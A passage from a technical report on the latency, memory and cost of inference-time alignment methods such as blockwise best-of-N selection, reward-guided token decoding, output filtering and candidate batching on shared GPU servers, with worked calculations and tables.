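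The opening of a reply is also the hardest part to judge. Quamar and colleagues scored unfinished replies to 50 prompts and compared the scores with those of the finished replies. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. The rank correlation after the first block was 0.42, which means that the higher-scoring of two replies at that stage also scored higher when finished about 71 per cent of the time. Part of the rise from 0.51 to 0.97 is automatic, because a reply that is three-quarters complete shares most of its words with the final version.

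They take these figures as support for fixed-size blocks and consider cutting by uncertainty unnecessary overhead. But Li and colleagues found that fixed-length segments made ordinary reward models less accurate. The figure for the first block does not rule out their concern, because a wrong choice does the most damage there.

### What an early commitment risks

Best-of-N can reject a reply for a mistake in its last sentence. With blockwise selection, once the user has seen a block, the server can only look for the best continuation. If the first block gives a confident wrong answer, every candidate for the second block has to build on it or contradict it.

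Repeated selection can also carry the text far from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues use an upper bound on the KL divergence:

KL ≤ (ln K − (K − 1)/K) × number of blocks

For K = 4, the bracketed term is 1.386 − 0.75, or about 0.64, which is the bound for a 256-token reply chosen as a whole. The bound rises to 5.1 if the reply is chosen in eight blocks of 32 tokens, and to 10.2 in sixteen blocks of 16 tokens. The researchers limited their analysis to values below 10 because, citing earlier work, they expect significant overfitting to the reward above that level. The table gives the bound for a 256-token reply and the time to decode the first block at 15 milliseconds per token.

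| Block length | Decoding before first text | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.8 s | 0.64 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 0.96 s | 2.5 | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| 32 | 0.48 s | 5.1 | 9.6 | 14.7 |
| 16 | 0.24 s | 10.2 | 19.3 | 29.4 |

Halving the block length halves the decoding time before the first text appears but doubles the bound. The bound also grows with reply length, and with four candidates it reaches 10.2 for a 500-token reply in 32-token blocks.

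There are two reasons not to treat 10 as a hard limit. The formula gives only the maximum divergence, and the actual divergence may be much lower. The bound is also a weak guide to quality. Son and colleagues list a bound of about 28 for their 16-token blocks, yet GPT-4o preferred those replies to ordinary ones 59.1 per cent of the time on the weaker goal. For best-of-16, which has a bound of only 1.8, the figure was 52.6 per cent when whole replies were chosen by their weaker score. They attribute this poor result to overfitting to the harmlessness model, which the small divergence didn't prevent.

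Mudgal and colleagues found that smaller blocks gave worse results, an apparent conflict with these findings, but they compared methods at the same divergence, whereas Son and colleagues kept the number of candidates constant. With 16 candidates at every block length, shorter blocks mean more rounds of selection and a stronger push towards the reward. This can improve results when the scorer is good, but shorter blocks give less improvement for the same divergence. Mudgal and colleagues tested no blocks longer than 32 tokens, reasoning that the efficiency gains over best-of-N would disappear.

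CARDS may have overfit to the reward model that guided its search. In Li and colleagues' tests with Mistral, its replies scored 12.49 on that reward model, compared with 7.61 for best-of-20, while GPT-4's rating rose only from 7.45 to 7.65 on a ten-point scale. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but an operator should check the results with a judge that wasn't used to choose the text.

### Can the server work while the user reads?

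A server usually generates text much faster than people read it. At 15 milliseconds per token, a 32-token block takes about 0.5 seconds to generate. The block contains about 24 English words, which take 6 seconds to read at four words a second. The server has 5.5 seconds to spare before the reader needs the next block.

A reader will not have to wait as long as each block takes less time to prepare than the previous one takes to read:

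M × TPOT + scoring and other delays < M × 0.19 seconds

where 0.19 seconds is the reading time per token. Ordinary blockwise selection meets this condition easily in the measurements of Son and colleagues, where a 16-token block took 0.5 seconds to prepare and would take 3 seconds to read. CARDS did not meet it on the hardware that Li and colleagues used. It took 29 or 45 seconds to produce 128 tokens, which a person would read in 24.

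An operator could use the spare time to generate more candidates for later blocks or run a larger scorer. The server could also prioritize users who are still waiting for their first word and postpone work for those who have unread text.

Another option is to make the later blocks much longer. Suppose a server chooses two 32-token blocks in the usual way, then runs best-of-16 on the rest of a 500-token reply. The user takes 12 seconds to read the first two blocks. The server needs half a second of that time for the second block, which leaves 11.5 seconds for the rest of the reply. If the remaining text varies in length as much as in the earlier best-of-16 example, the longest candidate has about 700 tokens and takes 10.5 seconds to generate. If scoring took less than a second, the rest of the reply would be ready just before the user reached it. With only three rounds of selection, the divergence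 bound would be 5.5, compared with 29.4 for sixteen short blocks. The server could also use an ordinary reward model for the final choice, because the model would be scoring complete replies.

None of this helps with the first block, because the user has nothing to read yet. Unfortunately, Quamar and colleagues found extra candidates most useful for that block.

The argument depends on people reading every word at a steady pace. Someone looking for a date or a line of code may skip most of a block in a second and then wait for the next one. In the latency experiment by Tan and colleagues, text streamed at 25 tokens a second, nearly five times the pace assumed here, so users may also be used to text appearing well before they read it. Slowing the server to reading speed would also break the MLPerf limits, because four words a second is a TPOT of about 190 milliseconds and even the looser limit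 for GPT-OSS is 80 milliseconds.

A program doesn't spend time reading the reply, so if it needs valid JSON or a complete function, every pause between blocks delays its next step. Speech leaves more time to choose the next block. At 150 words a minute, a voice assistant takes nearly 10 seconds to speak a 32-token block, and the listener can't skip ahead. Blockwise selection could therefore suit voice products, where people are least willing to wait for the first word.

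### Showing text before judging it

Blockwise selection holds back each block until the scorer has evaluated it. A service could instead show text immediately and withdraw it if it fails the check. Output filters, which check a reply for forbidden content, can work either way, and the choice affects how long users wait and what they may see.

Suppose a filter checks 200 tokens at a time and each check takes 0.2 seconds. If the model generates a token every 15 milliseconds, holding the first chunk until it has been checked delays the first word by 3.2 seconds. Showing the text as it is generated adds no delay, but a forbidden sentence at the start of the chunk stays on the screen for about 3.2 seconds, long enough to read 13 words. A forbidden sentence near the end is less likely to be read, because the text appears much faster than people can read and the filter finishes soon afterwards.

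Smaller chunks reduce the delay or exposure, to about 0.7 seconds with 32 tokens. But the filter then has to run 16 times for a 500-token reply instead of three, and each check covers less new text. More checks also create more chances of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly rejects 1 per cent of chunks and its errors are independent, it interrupts about 3 per cent of harmless replies with the larger chunks and 15 per cent with the smaller ones.

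A filter can withdraw text it has already shown because most text passes, but blockwise selection would replace text too often for readers to tolerate. If the server showed one of four equally promising candidates before the scorer finished, it would have to replace that text three times out of four. Showing every segment that CARDS draws would be worse, because the method discarded about 77 per cent of the generated tokens with Mistral and 85 per cent with Llama.

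Withdrawing text also requires control over the display. A chat application can remove a paragraph from the screen, although the user may already have read or copied it. A program that receives the stream through an API may have stored the text or run a command from it before the warning arrives, so it is safer to hold the text until the filter has checked it. If the program needs the complete reply anyway, this adds only the time for the last check, because the filter can check earlier chunks while the model generates later ones.

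## What does guiding every token with a reward model cost?

With token-level guidance, the server can show each token as soon as it has sampled it, so the user doesn't have to wait for a block or a finished candidate. But the text arrives more slowly, because the extra work recurs at every step and lengthens the time per output token (TPOT):

guided TPOT = base model's step + guide's step + time to combine their outputs

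The guide is whatever supplies the reward signal, from a full reward model to a small network attached to the base model. If the guide is a separate model, it must also process the prompt, which adds to the time to first token (TTFT).

If guidance adds 5 milliseconds to a 15-millisecond step, a 500-token reply takes 10 seconds to decode instead of 7.5, though the first word arrives almost as early as before. Most readers would hardly notice the difference, but a service that was just meeting the interactive MLPerf limit for GPT-OSS would exceed it by a third.

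The time a reward model adds to decoding depends mainly on how many tokens it processes at each step and how many of its weights the GPU has to fetch, since memory traffic limits decoding speed.

### Scoring each likely token with a full reward model

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, proposed a direct way to guide decoding with an ordinary reward model. The greedy version works as follows:

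1. The base model computes its logits, and the server keeps the k most likely tokens.
2. The server appends each of these tokens to the text so far, and the reward model scores the k resulting texts.
3. The server multiplies each score by a weight w and adds it to the token's logit.
4. The token with the highest total becomes the next token of the reply.

With w = 0.5, a token with a logit of 5.0 and a reward of 1.0 scores 5.5. It ranks below a token with a logit of 4.2 and a reward of 3.0, which scores 5.7. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses ARGS as one of its baselines, with k = 25 and a weight of 0.5 or 1.0 depending on the benchmark.

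Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56 per cent over ordinary greedy decoding. In a GPT-4 evaluation, ARGS replies won or tied 64.33 per cent of the time.

If the reward model keeps nothing from one step to the next, it must reread the prompt and the unfinished reply for every candidate token. With a 100-token prompt and 25 candidates, it reads 2,525 tokens to choose the first token of the reply and 5,700 to choose the 128th, so the stream slows down as the reply grows. The total for a 128-token reply is 526,400 tokens. A reward model with eight billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations per token, so this would take an A100 GPU 27 seconds even at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second.

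In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran ARGS on A100 GPUs, mainly with base and reward models of eight billion parameters each, and measured an average of 14.05 seconds per prompt. They use a 128-token reply to estimate the overhead of their own addition to ARGS. If the timed replies were also that long, ARGS took about 110 milliseconds per token.

At that speed the text still appears faster than people read, but a 500-token reply would take 55 seconds. ARGS would also miss both MLPerf speed limits for the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B, the looser of which is 100 milliseconds per token. These were research runs rather than a tuned service, and better software could probably reduce the time considerably.

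The scores may also be poor. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) shows that a reward model trained only on complete replies can give arbitrary scores to unfinished text. In the extreme case, it could score every unfinished reply as zero and still rank all the finished ones correctly. The server would then run the reward model at every step but get no guidance until the end. In the paper's experiments, guidance from reward models trained only on complete replies did worse than models trained with reinforcement learning or DPO.

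### Reusing the reward model's earlier work

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) uses a reward model that reads only from left to right, like the language model. Its internal representation of a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, and stays valid as the text grows. The server can therefore cache these representations and run the reward model only on the new candidate tokens, instead of reprocessing the whole text at every step.

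In the example above, the reward model would process the 100-token prompt once and then 25 tokens per step. That comes to 3,300 tokens for the whole reply, about 160 times fewer than without the cache.

The sampling rule resembles the one in ARGS. The server takes the k most likely tokens, gets a predicted reward for each, and uses those rewards to adjust the tokens' probabilities before sampling. Unlike in ARGS, the loss covers every prefix of a text as well as the complete text, which trains the reward model to score partial replies.

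The reward model in those experiments was GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. Its weights take up 0.25 gigabytes at two bytes each, compared with 16 gigabytes for a base model with eight billion parameters. A model this small can learn to recognise a simple attribute such as toxicity, but it probably cannot judge whether medical advice is sound.

Caching also works with a larger reward model, provided it processes text from left to right. If the reward model had eight billion parameters, the server would still have to fetch another 16 gigabytes of weights per step, whether it scored one candidate or 25. For a single user, scoring 25 candidates takes little longer than scoring one, because the GPU spends most of the step fetching weights. With 32 users, the reward model would have to process 800 candidate tokens per step, and the arithmetic would start to add noticeable time.

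Wang and colleagues add an end marker to each unfinished reply before scoring it, so the reward model treats the text as complete. This raises the number of new tokens per candidate from one to two. They suspect scoring partial replies this way makes the rewards noisier, which could explain why ARGS worked best with a lower reward strength than guidance from a value function (0.5 compared with 1.5).

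### Scoring the whole vocabulary in one pass

A guide doesn't need to process each candidate token separately if it returns scores for the whole vocabulary at once, as a language model does with logits. It then processes only one new token per step.

Mudgal and colleagues use their value function in this way in the token-by-token version of Controlled Decoding. The server samples from

p(token) ∝ base probability × exp(λ × predicted final reward)

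where λ sets the strength of the guidance. The method calls the value function once per token, whereas blockwise selection calls it only at the end of each block. In their main experiments, both the base model and the value function came from PaLM 2-XXS. The server therefore ran two models of about the same size at every step and fetched roughly twice as many weights.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) also proposes a reward model that scores all possible next tokens at once. Training explicitly teaches the model to pick the highest-reward token at each step, because the paper's analysis found that existing reward models choose poor continuations of unfinished text. The paper reports faster inference and strong alignment.

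*GenARM* (2024) gets its token scores from a second language model. As *PARM* (2025) describes the method, the reward of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities that this model gives to its tokens. Training uses pairs of better and worse replies, as with an ordinary reward model, but the total score now splits into one part per token. The server can add each part as it decodes:

p(token) ∝ base probability × (guide probability)^λ

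Suppose the base model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the guide gives them 20, 70 and 10 per cent. At λ = 1, the products are 0.12, 0.21 and 0.01, which normalise to 35, 62 and 3 per cent. At λ = 0.5, the first two tokens get 49 and 46 per cent.

The guide can be much smaller than the base model. In *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter guide to reduce errors in base models with 7 to 27.5 billion parameters that answer questions about images. Each token needs one pass through each model, and the researchers call the overhead "negligible".

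That description is hard to reconcile with the number of weights. The guide adds 21 per cent to the weights of the smallest base model and about 5 per cent to those of the largest, DeepSeek-VL2. But DeepSeek-VL2 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 4.5 billion of its weights for each token, so the guide adds about a third to the weights in use. The overhead is small mainly in comparison with methods that generate several complete answers.

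Serving several preferences at once can multiply the number of reward model passes per token. *UniARM* (2026) explains that GenARM combines separately trained reward models, one for each goal, so a service that balances helpfulness, harmlessness and humour would need three passes per token. *PARM* instead trains one reward model and adjusts its parameters to the user's chosen balance, so it needs only one.

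The guide and the base model also need to use the same tokens, so Wang and colleagues chose reward models with the same tokenizer as their base models. If the tokenizers differ, the method for vision-language models turns the guide's most likely tokens back into text and splits that text again with the base model's tokenizer. This adds work at every step and discards the guide's probabilities for less likely tokens.

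### Working on the base model's hidden states

By the time the guide needs to score the text, the base model has already processed it into a vector of numbers called a hidden state. A small network can use that vector instead of processing the text again.

Wang and colleagues trained such a network as a value function for Qwen3-8B. It takes the hidden state from the model's last layer as input and has two layers, with 8,192 and 4,096 units. It has about 67 million weights, less than 1 per cent of the base model's total, and needs no KV cache of its own.

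A network that returns one score for the text so far can't rank candidates for the next token by itself. Either the server would have to run each candidate through the base model to get its hidden state, or the network would need a separate output for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, those outputs would add about 600 million weights.

RE-Control, a method that Kong and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this problem by changing the hidden state itself. The value function predicts the reward from the hidden state h, and its gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise that prediction most. The server moves the state a short distance in that direction and may repeat the step several times:

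h ← h + step size × gradient of the predicted reward

The base model then computes the next-token probabilities from the changed state. Each edit needs a forward and a backward pass through the small network, and the edits must run one after another. Ten edits with a 67-million-weight network would mean fetching its weights 20 times, or about 2.7 gigabytes. This is much less than a second large model requires, but more than the network's size suggests.

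*Pref-CTRL* (2026) trains the value function on preferences between replies. It reports better results than RE-Control and performance similar to DPO. The results depend on careful tuning of the step size and number of steps, and the best settings may differ between subjects. The experiments cover only single-turn prompts. More steps could improve the reply, but each one delays the next token.

A faster guide can also be a weaker one. Wang and colleagues compared ARGS with their small value function on two datasets, using Qwen3-8B as the base model. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the average reward was 2.76 without guidance, 3.09 with the value function and 3.23 with ARGS. On questions from Reddit, the figures were 2.95, 3.10 and 3.26. With Llama3-8B, the value function did not improve the reward on either dataset, while ARGS raised it on both. The same reward model guided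 ARGS and produced these scores, which gives ARGS an advantage, but the value function's failure with Llama3-8B still suggests that speed alone is a poor basis for choosing a guide.

### The minimum time per token

The table estimates the minimum time per decoding step for one user on an A100 that reads two terabytes a second from memory. The base model has eight billion parameters, and each weight in every model takes up two bytes. The estimates assume that the models run one after the other and that combining their outputs takes no time. The row without a cache uses the earlier example of a 100-token prompt and a 128-token reply.

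| Design | Tokens through the guide per step | Weights fetched per step | Shortest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0 | 16 GB | 8 ms |
| 25 candidates, 8B reward model, no cache | about 4,100 | 32 GB | 220 ms |
| 25 candidates, 8B reward model, cached | 25 | 32 GB | 16 ms |
| 25 candidates, GPT-2 small, cached | 25 | 16.2 GB | 8.1 ms |
| Whole vocabulary, 8B guide | 1 | 32 GB | 16 ms |
| Whole vocabulary, 1.5B guide | 1 | 19 GB | 9.5 ms |
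| Ten edits to the hidden state, 67M network | 0 | 18.7 GB | 9.3 ms |

The 110 milliseconds for ARGS fall between the estimates with and without a cache. Fewer candidates, partial caching or inefficient software could explain this.

A guide that scores the whole vocabulary can run on a second GPU at the same time as the base model, because it needs only the text so far. The step then takes as long as the slower model plus the time to combine the outputs. The table doesn't show this advantage over ARGS, where the reward model can't start until the base model has produced its most likely tokens.

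### Why a small guide slows decoding more than its size suggests

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, measured the time for a method that combines two models at every token. It uses no reward model. Its purpose is to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text, so it pairs a powerful "risky" model with a small "safe" one that has seen only public-domain and openly licensed text. The server multiplies their probabilities, as in GenARM, with exponents that add up to one:

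p(token) ∝ (safe probability)^a × (risky probability)^(1 − a)

The server chooses a new value of *a* at each step to keep the result within a set divergence from the safe model. Apart from the search for *a*, the overhead is therefore a good guide to GenARM's with models of the same sizes.

He and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and their own TinyComma 1.8B as the safe one, on two H200 GPUs. They also timed other ways of reducing copying:

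| Method | TTFT | Slowdown in tokens per second | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 181.3 ms | 1.0× | 140 billion |
| Anchored Decoding | 195.9 ms | 1.1× | 143.6 billion |
| TokenSwap (both models) | 204.0 ms | 1.3× | 143.6 billion |
| CP-Fuse (both models) | 210.6 ms | 1.3× | 143.6 billion |
| RCAD (two passes of the 70B model) | 223.6 ms | 2.0× | 280 billion |

Anchored Decoding delays the first token by 15 milliseconds. If the 70B model took 15 milliseconds per token, a 500-token reply would finish about three quarters of a second later. These delays are small compared with the 13.5 seconds that best-of-16 takes to show its first word at the same speed.

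Decoding takes about 10 per cent longer, although the arithmetic grows by only 2.6 per cent. He and colleagues consider this difference consistent with limits on memory bandwidth and synchronisation when the server combines the logits.

The extra weights account for part of the difference. The large model takes 140 gigabytes, so each of the two GPUs fetches 70 gigabytes per token. An H200 can fetch about 4.8 terabytes a second, so each step takes at least 14.6 milliseconds. A 10 per cent slowdown adds about 1.5 milliseconds to that. If the small model sits on one GPU while the other is idle, fetching its 3.6 gigabytes takes 0.75 milliseconds, or about half of the added time.

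The rest probably comes from work that doesn't shrink with the size of the guide. A small model still has to run dozens of layers in order, and the GPU takes some time to start each operation. The server then gathers two lists of more than 100,000 logits, combines them and searches for the right exponent. It can't sample a token or begin the next step until this is done.

Two other measurements by He and colleagues support this explanation. TokenSwap and CP-Fuse use the same two models and the same amount of arithmetic as Anchored Decoding, but they slow decoding by a factor of 1.3, so the way a program combines the outputs matters. TinyComma, run alone, takes 80.1 milliseconds to produce its first token, which is 44 per cent as long as a model 39 times its size takes.

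Decoding takes even more computation when the models use different tokenizers. He et al. offer a version that works on single bytes, so it can combine models with different vocabularies. An English token is about four bytes long, so the same text needs about four times as many decoding steps.

### What vLLM allows

vLLM's hook between the forward pass and the sampler is a logits processor, a piece of code that receives the logits and returns changed ones. Earlier versions let users pass their own function with each request. vLLM removed this feature in the V1 engine and now supports only processors that the operator sets up for the whole server.

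vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* describes the current rules, parts of which may still change. The engine loads all processors at startup and can't add one later for an individual request. A request can still carry settings for a processor that is already there, such as the strength of the guidance or the user's preferred balance of goals. Personalised guidance therefore remains possible, but the operator has to install the guide in advance.

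A processor acts on the whole batch at once. At each step it receives a table with one row of logits per position and one column per vocabulary token, and the order of the rows changes from step to step. This suits a grammar or a list of banned words, which needs little more than the text so far. A guide that is itself a language model needs several things that the interface does not supply:

- **Its own KV cache.** A guide based on Llama 3 8B stores about 131 kilobytes per token, so 200 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would take up 26 gigabytes. The developer has to reserve this memory alongside the base model's weights and cache.
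- **A signal that a request has ended.** vLLM calls the processor when a request enters the batch, but has no corresponding call when it leaves. The engine simply reuses the slot for a later request. Unless the developer tracks finished requests separately, the guide's cache for an old conversation stays in memory until then.
- **A schedule for reading prompts.** The guide has to read each new prompt before it can help. If it does this inside the processor, every other user in the batch waits. vLLM splits long prompts for the base model to prevent such pauses, but it doesn't do so for a model hidden inside a processor.

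Speculative decoding could recover some of the lost speed, but it complicates guiding. The processor then receives at least one row per drafted token, and the guide has to score each position as if the drafted tokens before it were already part of the reply. If the large model rejects a drafted token, the guide must also discard its cache entries for that token and everything after it.

This interface can't be used to edit hidden states. The processor can read the token history and change the logits, but it runs after the base model has finished its computation and doesn't receive the hidden states. To edit them, a developer would have to modify the model's code inside the engine.

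The engine calls the processor only after the base model has produced its logits, so a guide that starts then adds its full running time to every step. To run the two models in parallel, a developer would have to start the guide earlier, for example in a separate process on another GPU, and use the processor only to collect the scores.

### A comparison with grammar constraints

Grammar constraints act at the same point in the decoding step as reward-model guidance, so they give an idea of how much overhead even a simple intervention adds without a second model.

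Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the speed of vLLM 0.23 with and without a constraint that forced valid JSON output. The constraint slowed vLLM by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, less than the predicted factor of at least 2. The last column converts this slowdown into added time per step, assuming the batch stayed full.

| Model | Batch size | Tokens per second, free | Tokens per second, constrained | Slowdown | Added per step |
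|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 1,155 | 908 | 1.27× | 1.9 ms |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 1,121 | 1,063 | 1.05× | 0.4 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 4,387 | 3,685 | 1.19× | 1.4 ms |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,460 | 4,156 | 1.07× | 0.5 ms |

Verma suggests that the engine now works out the allowed tokens while the base model is running, but did not measure this directly. This is possible because the grammar check depends only on the text so far. A guide that scores the whole vocabulary could also run at the same time as the base model, but ARGS needs the base model's most likely tokens first.

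The constraint affected some answers much more than it affected speed. Llama-3.1-8B solved 80.5 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems when Verma only asked for JSON in the prompt, but 55.2 per cent when the engine enforced the format token by token. Qwen3-8B lost only 1.2 percentage points under the same constraint, although it slowed down more than Llama did.

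## What do extra candidates cost when many people share the machine?

Most of the delays calculated so far apply to a GPU with spare capacity. On a machine already serving dozens of people, a request for 16 candidates can make everyone's text arrive much more slowly. How much slower depends on what limits the speed of each decode step.

### When do extra sequences stop being free?

Call each text in progress a sequence, so that a user with 16 candidates accounts for 16 sequences. At every step, the GPU fetches each weight from memory once and uses it for all the sequences in the batch. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and each sequence needs two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 GPU can fetch about 3.35 terabytes a second and perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. For a model with P weights and a batch of B sequences, this gives:

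fetching time = 2 × P / 3.35 trillion seconds

arithmetic time = 2 × P × B / 989 trillion seconds

The two times are equal when B is 989 / 3.35, or about 295 sequences. In a smaller batch, the arithmetic units are idle for part of the step while the weights load, so extra sequences add little time. In a larger batch, the arithmetic takes longer than loading the weights, so every extra sequence lengthens the step.

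With a model of eight billion parameters, fetching the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds per decoding step. The arithmetic takes 0.016 milliseconds for one sequence and 0.26 for 16, so a lone user gets best-of-16 at almost the same speed as a single reply. A hundred users with one reply each need 1.6 milliseconds of arithmetic, which still fits within the fetching time. If each user asks for 16 candidates, the arithmetic takes 26 milliseconds and the step becomes more than five times as long. With 16 candidates each, the arithmetic begins to take longer than the fetching at about 18 users.

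The crossover varies with the hardware and the precision of the weights. For the A100 in the earlier examples, it is about 156 sequences. Storing the weights at eight bits while calculating at 16 bits halves the H100's crossover to about 148, because the weights load faster. A high crossover can also result from slow memory. *SLIM* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the H100 with a memory bandwidth of only 1.62 terabytes a second. That version's crossover is about 610 sequences, because fetching the weights takes about twice as long.

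Verma measured the effect with Qwen3-8B on one H100, using school mathematics problems, a 256-token limit on replies and an assumed GPU price of $4 an hour.

| Sequences in the batch | Latency | Tokens per second | GPU cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.83 s | 140 | $7.96 |
| 8 | 1.92 s | 947 | $1.17 |
| 32 | 2.13 s | 3,377 | $0.33 |
| 128 | 2.82 s | 10,230 | $0.11 |

Compared with a single sequence, a batch of 32 added 16 per cent to the latency and a batch of 128 added 54 per cent. The cost per token fell sharply, but best-of-N discards most of the tokens it generates. Suppose eight people share the machine and each gets 16 candidates, making a batch of 128 sequences. A million tokens that users see then cost 16 × $0.11, or about $1.74. Without the extra candidates, they would have cost $1.17, so best-of-16 adds about half. If 128 people were already using the machine,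 best-of-16 would raise the cost per million visible tokens sixteenfold, from $0.11 to $1.74.

When a machine has spare capacity, generating candidates in parallel can also improve an answer faster than reasoning for longer. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model solve a set of mathematics problems by either writing one longer solution or voting among several shorter ones. Voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster, although the longer solutions used fewer tokens.

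### Long contexts use up the spare capacity sooner

The calculation above covers only the weights. The machine also has to read each sequence's KV cache at every step, so this traffic grows with the batch. With Llama 3 8B, the cache for a context of 1,000 tokens takes up 131 megabytes. At that length, the caches of 122 sequences are as large as the model's weights, so memory traffic doubles well before the batch reaches 295. At 10,000 tokens, 12 sequences are enough to double it.

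Recasens and colleagues measured where GPU time went as they enlarged batches for Mistral-7B, which stores the same amount of cache per token. Above 64 sequences, attention took more time than the feed-forward layers, the model's other large component. Attention performed only about four operations per byte fetched, whatever the batch size or context length. It used 28 per cent of the available memory bandwidth with four sequences and 92 per cent with 258. Throughput had levelled off by then, although the GPU's matrix units were active less than 30 per cent of the time on average. A server can therefore lack the memory bandwidth for extra candidates while most of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

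### Estimating the length of a step

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PipeMax*, estimate the length of a decode step with a simple formula. They use it to schedule offline work, but it applies equally well to candidates:

step time = α × sequences + β × total context + δ

Here α is the cost of the linear layers per sequence, β is the cost of attention per token of context, and δ is the fixed cost of a step. The total context is the sum of all the prompts and the text generated so far, counted in tokens. An operator measures the three constants on the machine in advance. For U users with N candidates each and an average context of C tokens per candidate, the formula becomes:

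step time = U × N × (α + β × C) + δ

With few users, δ makes up most of the step time, so N has little effect. As U grows, the first term becomes much larger than δ, and the step time becomes nearly proportional to N.

For an eight-billion-parameter model, Verma's latencies and the H100's bandwidth suggest roughly a fixed 7 milliseconds, plus 0.02 milliseconds per sequence and 0.04 milliseconds per 1,000 tokens of context. The table applies these values to contexts averaging 1,000 tokens. The last column uses the earlier best-of-16 example, in which the longest candidate has 765 tokens, and excludes prefill and scoring.

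| Users | Step, one reply each | Step, 16 candidates each | Decoding before best-of-16 shows a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 ms | 8.0 ms | 6.1 s |
| 10 | 7.6 ms | 16.6 ms | 12.7 s |
| 30 | 8.8 ms | 35.8 ms | 27.4 s |

The same best-of-16 request thus takes more than four times as long with 30 users as with one. If those 30 users were receiving ordinary streamed replies instead, they would barely notice a slowdown from sharing the machine.

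The formula counts only the total amount of context, but in *AlignedServe*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a case where the way context was divided among prompts also mattered. They ran a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on H100 GPUs with 64 short prompts, and each step took 13.49 milliseconds once the replies had reached 600 tokens. Replacing one short prompt with a 4,096-token prompt raised the step time to 18.29 milliseconds, replacing two raised it to 19.27, and replacing four raised it to 21.73. The formula would predict the same increase for every long prompt, but the first added 4.8 milliseconds and the second only 1.0. Bai and colleagues explain that the whole batch has to wait for the sequence with the longest context.

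This is probably a small problem among candidates for the same prompt, which have similar lengths. It matters more to the other people in the batch, because one user with a long document can slow 63 others by about a third. The formula seems reliable for estimating averages. *Pacing Branch Parallelism in LLM Serving* (Gandhi, Hari and colleagues, 2026) fitted a linear model with the same two variables and got an average error of 1.8 per cent for batches of 1 to 512 sequences.

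### How many candidates fit in memory?

The KV cache also limits how many sequences a server can run at once. For each token, Llama 3 8B stores a key and a value in each of 32 layers. Each key or value consists of 8 heads with 128 numbers per head, at two bytes per number:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB per token

A 1,000-token reply therefore needs 125 MiB (131 megabytes). *Requests of a FEATHER Must Flock Together* (Rathi, Preeti and Vutukuru, 2026) gives a consistent figure of 1.2 gigabytes for a 10,000-token request.

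On an 80-gigabyte card, the model's weights take up 16 gigabytes and leave 64 for the cache, enough for about 490 replies of 1,000 tokens. If the same card also holds an eight-billion-parameter reward model, 48 gigabytes remain, enough for about 366 replies. Best-of-16 uses 16 of those replies per user, so the card can serve 22 users at once instead of about 490. The drop is more than sixteenfold because the reward model also takes up memory.

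These figures exclude the prompts, the memory for intermediate results and the reward model's working space, so a real server has less room. When Verma loaded Qwen3-14B into vLLM on an 80-gigabyte H100, the engine reported space for 245,088 tokens. The simple calculation gives about 308,000, but Verma had limited vLLM to 85 per cent of the memory. The reported space is enough for 15 users with 16 candidates of 1,000 tokens each. Larger models need more cache per token and more memory for weights. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens would need about 133 gigabytes with Qwen3-32B. Thirty-two users with 16 candidates each would produce that many sequences.

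A server that runs short of memory may queue new requests. It may also pause a reply, discard its cache and recompute the cache later. Best-of-N makes memory demand harder to predict because a request with 16 candidates starts small but grows by 16 tokens at every step. The server can free a finished candidate's cache early, since an ordinary reward model needs only the text. While the candidates are still short, much of the memory they will eventually need is empty, and speculative rejection uses that space to start with more candidates.

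A batch can fit in memory and still run too slowly. If 22 users' candidates all reach 1,000 tokens together, each step would take 28 milliseconds by the rough constants above, just within the 30-millisecond interactive limit that NVIDIA lists for Llama 3.1 8B. If 490 ordinary replies filled the card, each step would take 36 milliseconds, which is over the limit.

Scoring also takes about a fifth of the total time on a full machine, so the earlier assumption that it takes no time is reasonable for one user but not for a full server. Reading 16 replies of 1,000 tokens with an eight-billion-parameter reward model takes at least 0.26 seconds on an H100. For 22 users that adds up to at least 5.7 seconds, compared with about 21 seconds to generate all their candidates.

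### What does sharing the prompt save?

PagedAttention, the memory system in vLLM, stores the prompt's cache once for all the candidates by pointing their sequences to the same blocks of memory. If the prompt has P tokens and each of N candidates has generated G tokens, sharing reduces the cache from N × (P + G) tokens to P + N × G. The table shows the effect for 16 candidates of 500 tokens each.

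| Prompt length | Tokens stored separately | Tokens stored with sharing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,600 | 8,100 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 24,000 | 9,000 | 63% |
| 4,000 | 72,000 | 12,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 168,000 | 18,000 | 89% |

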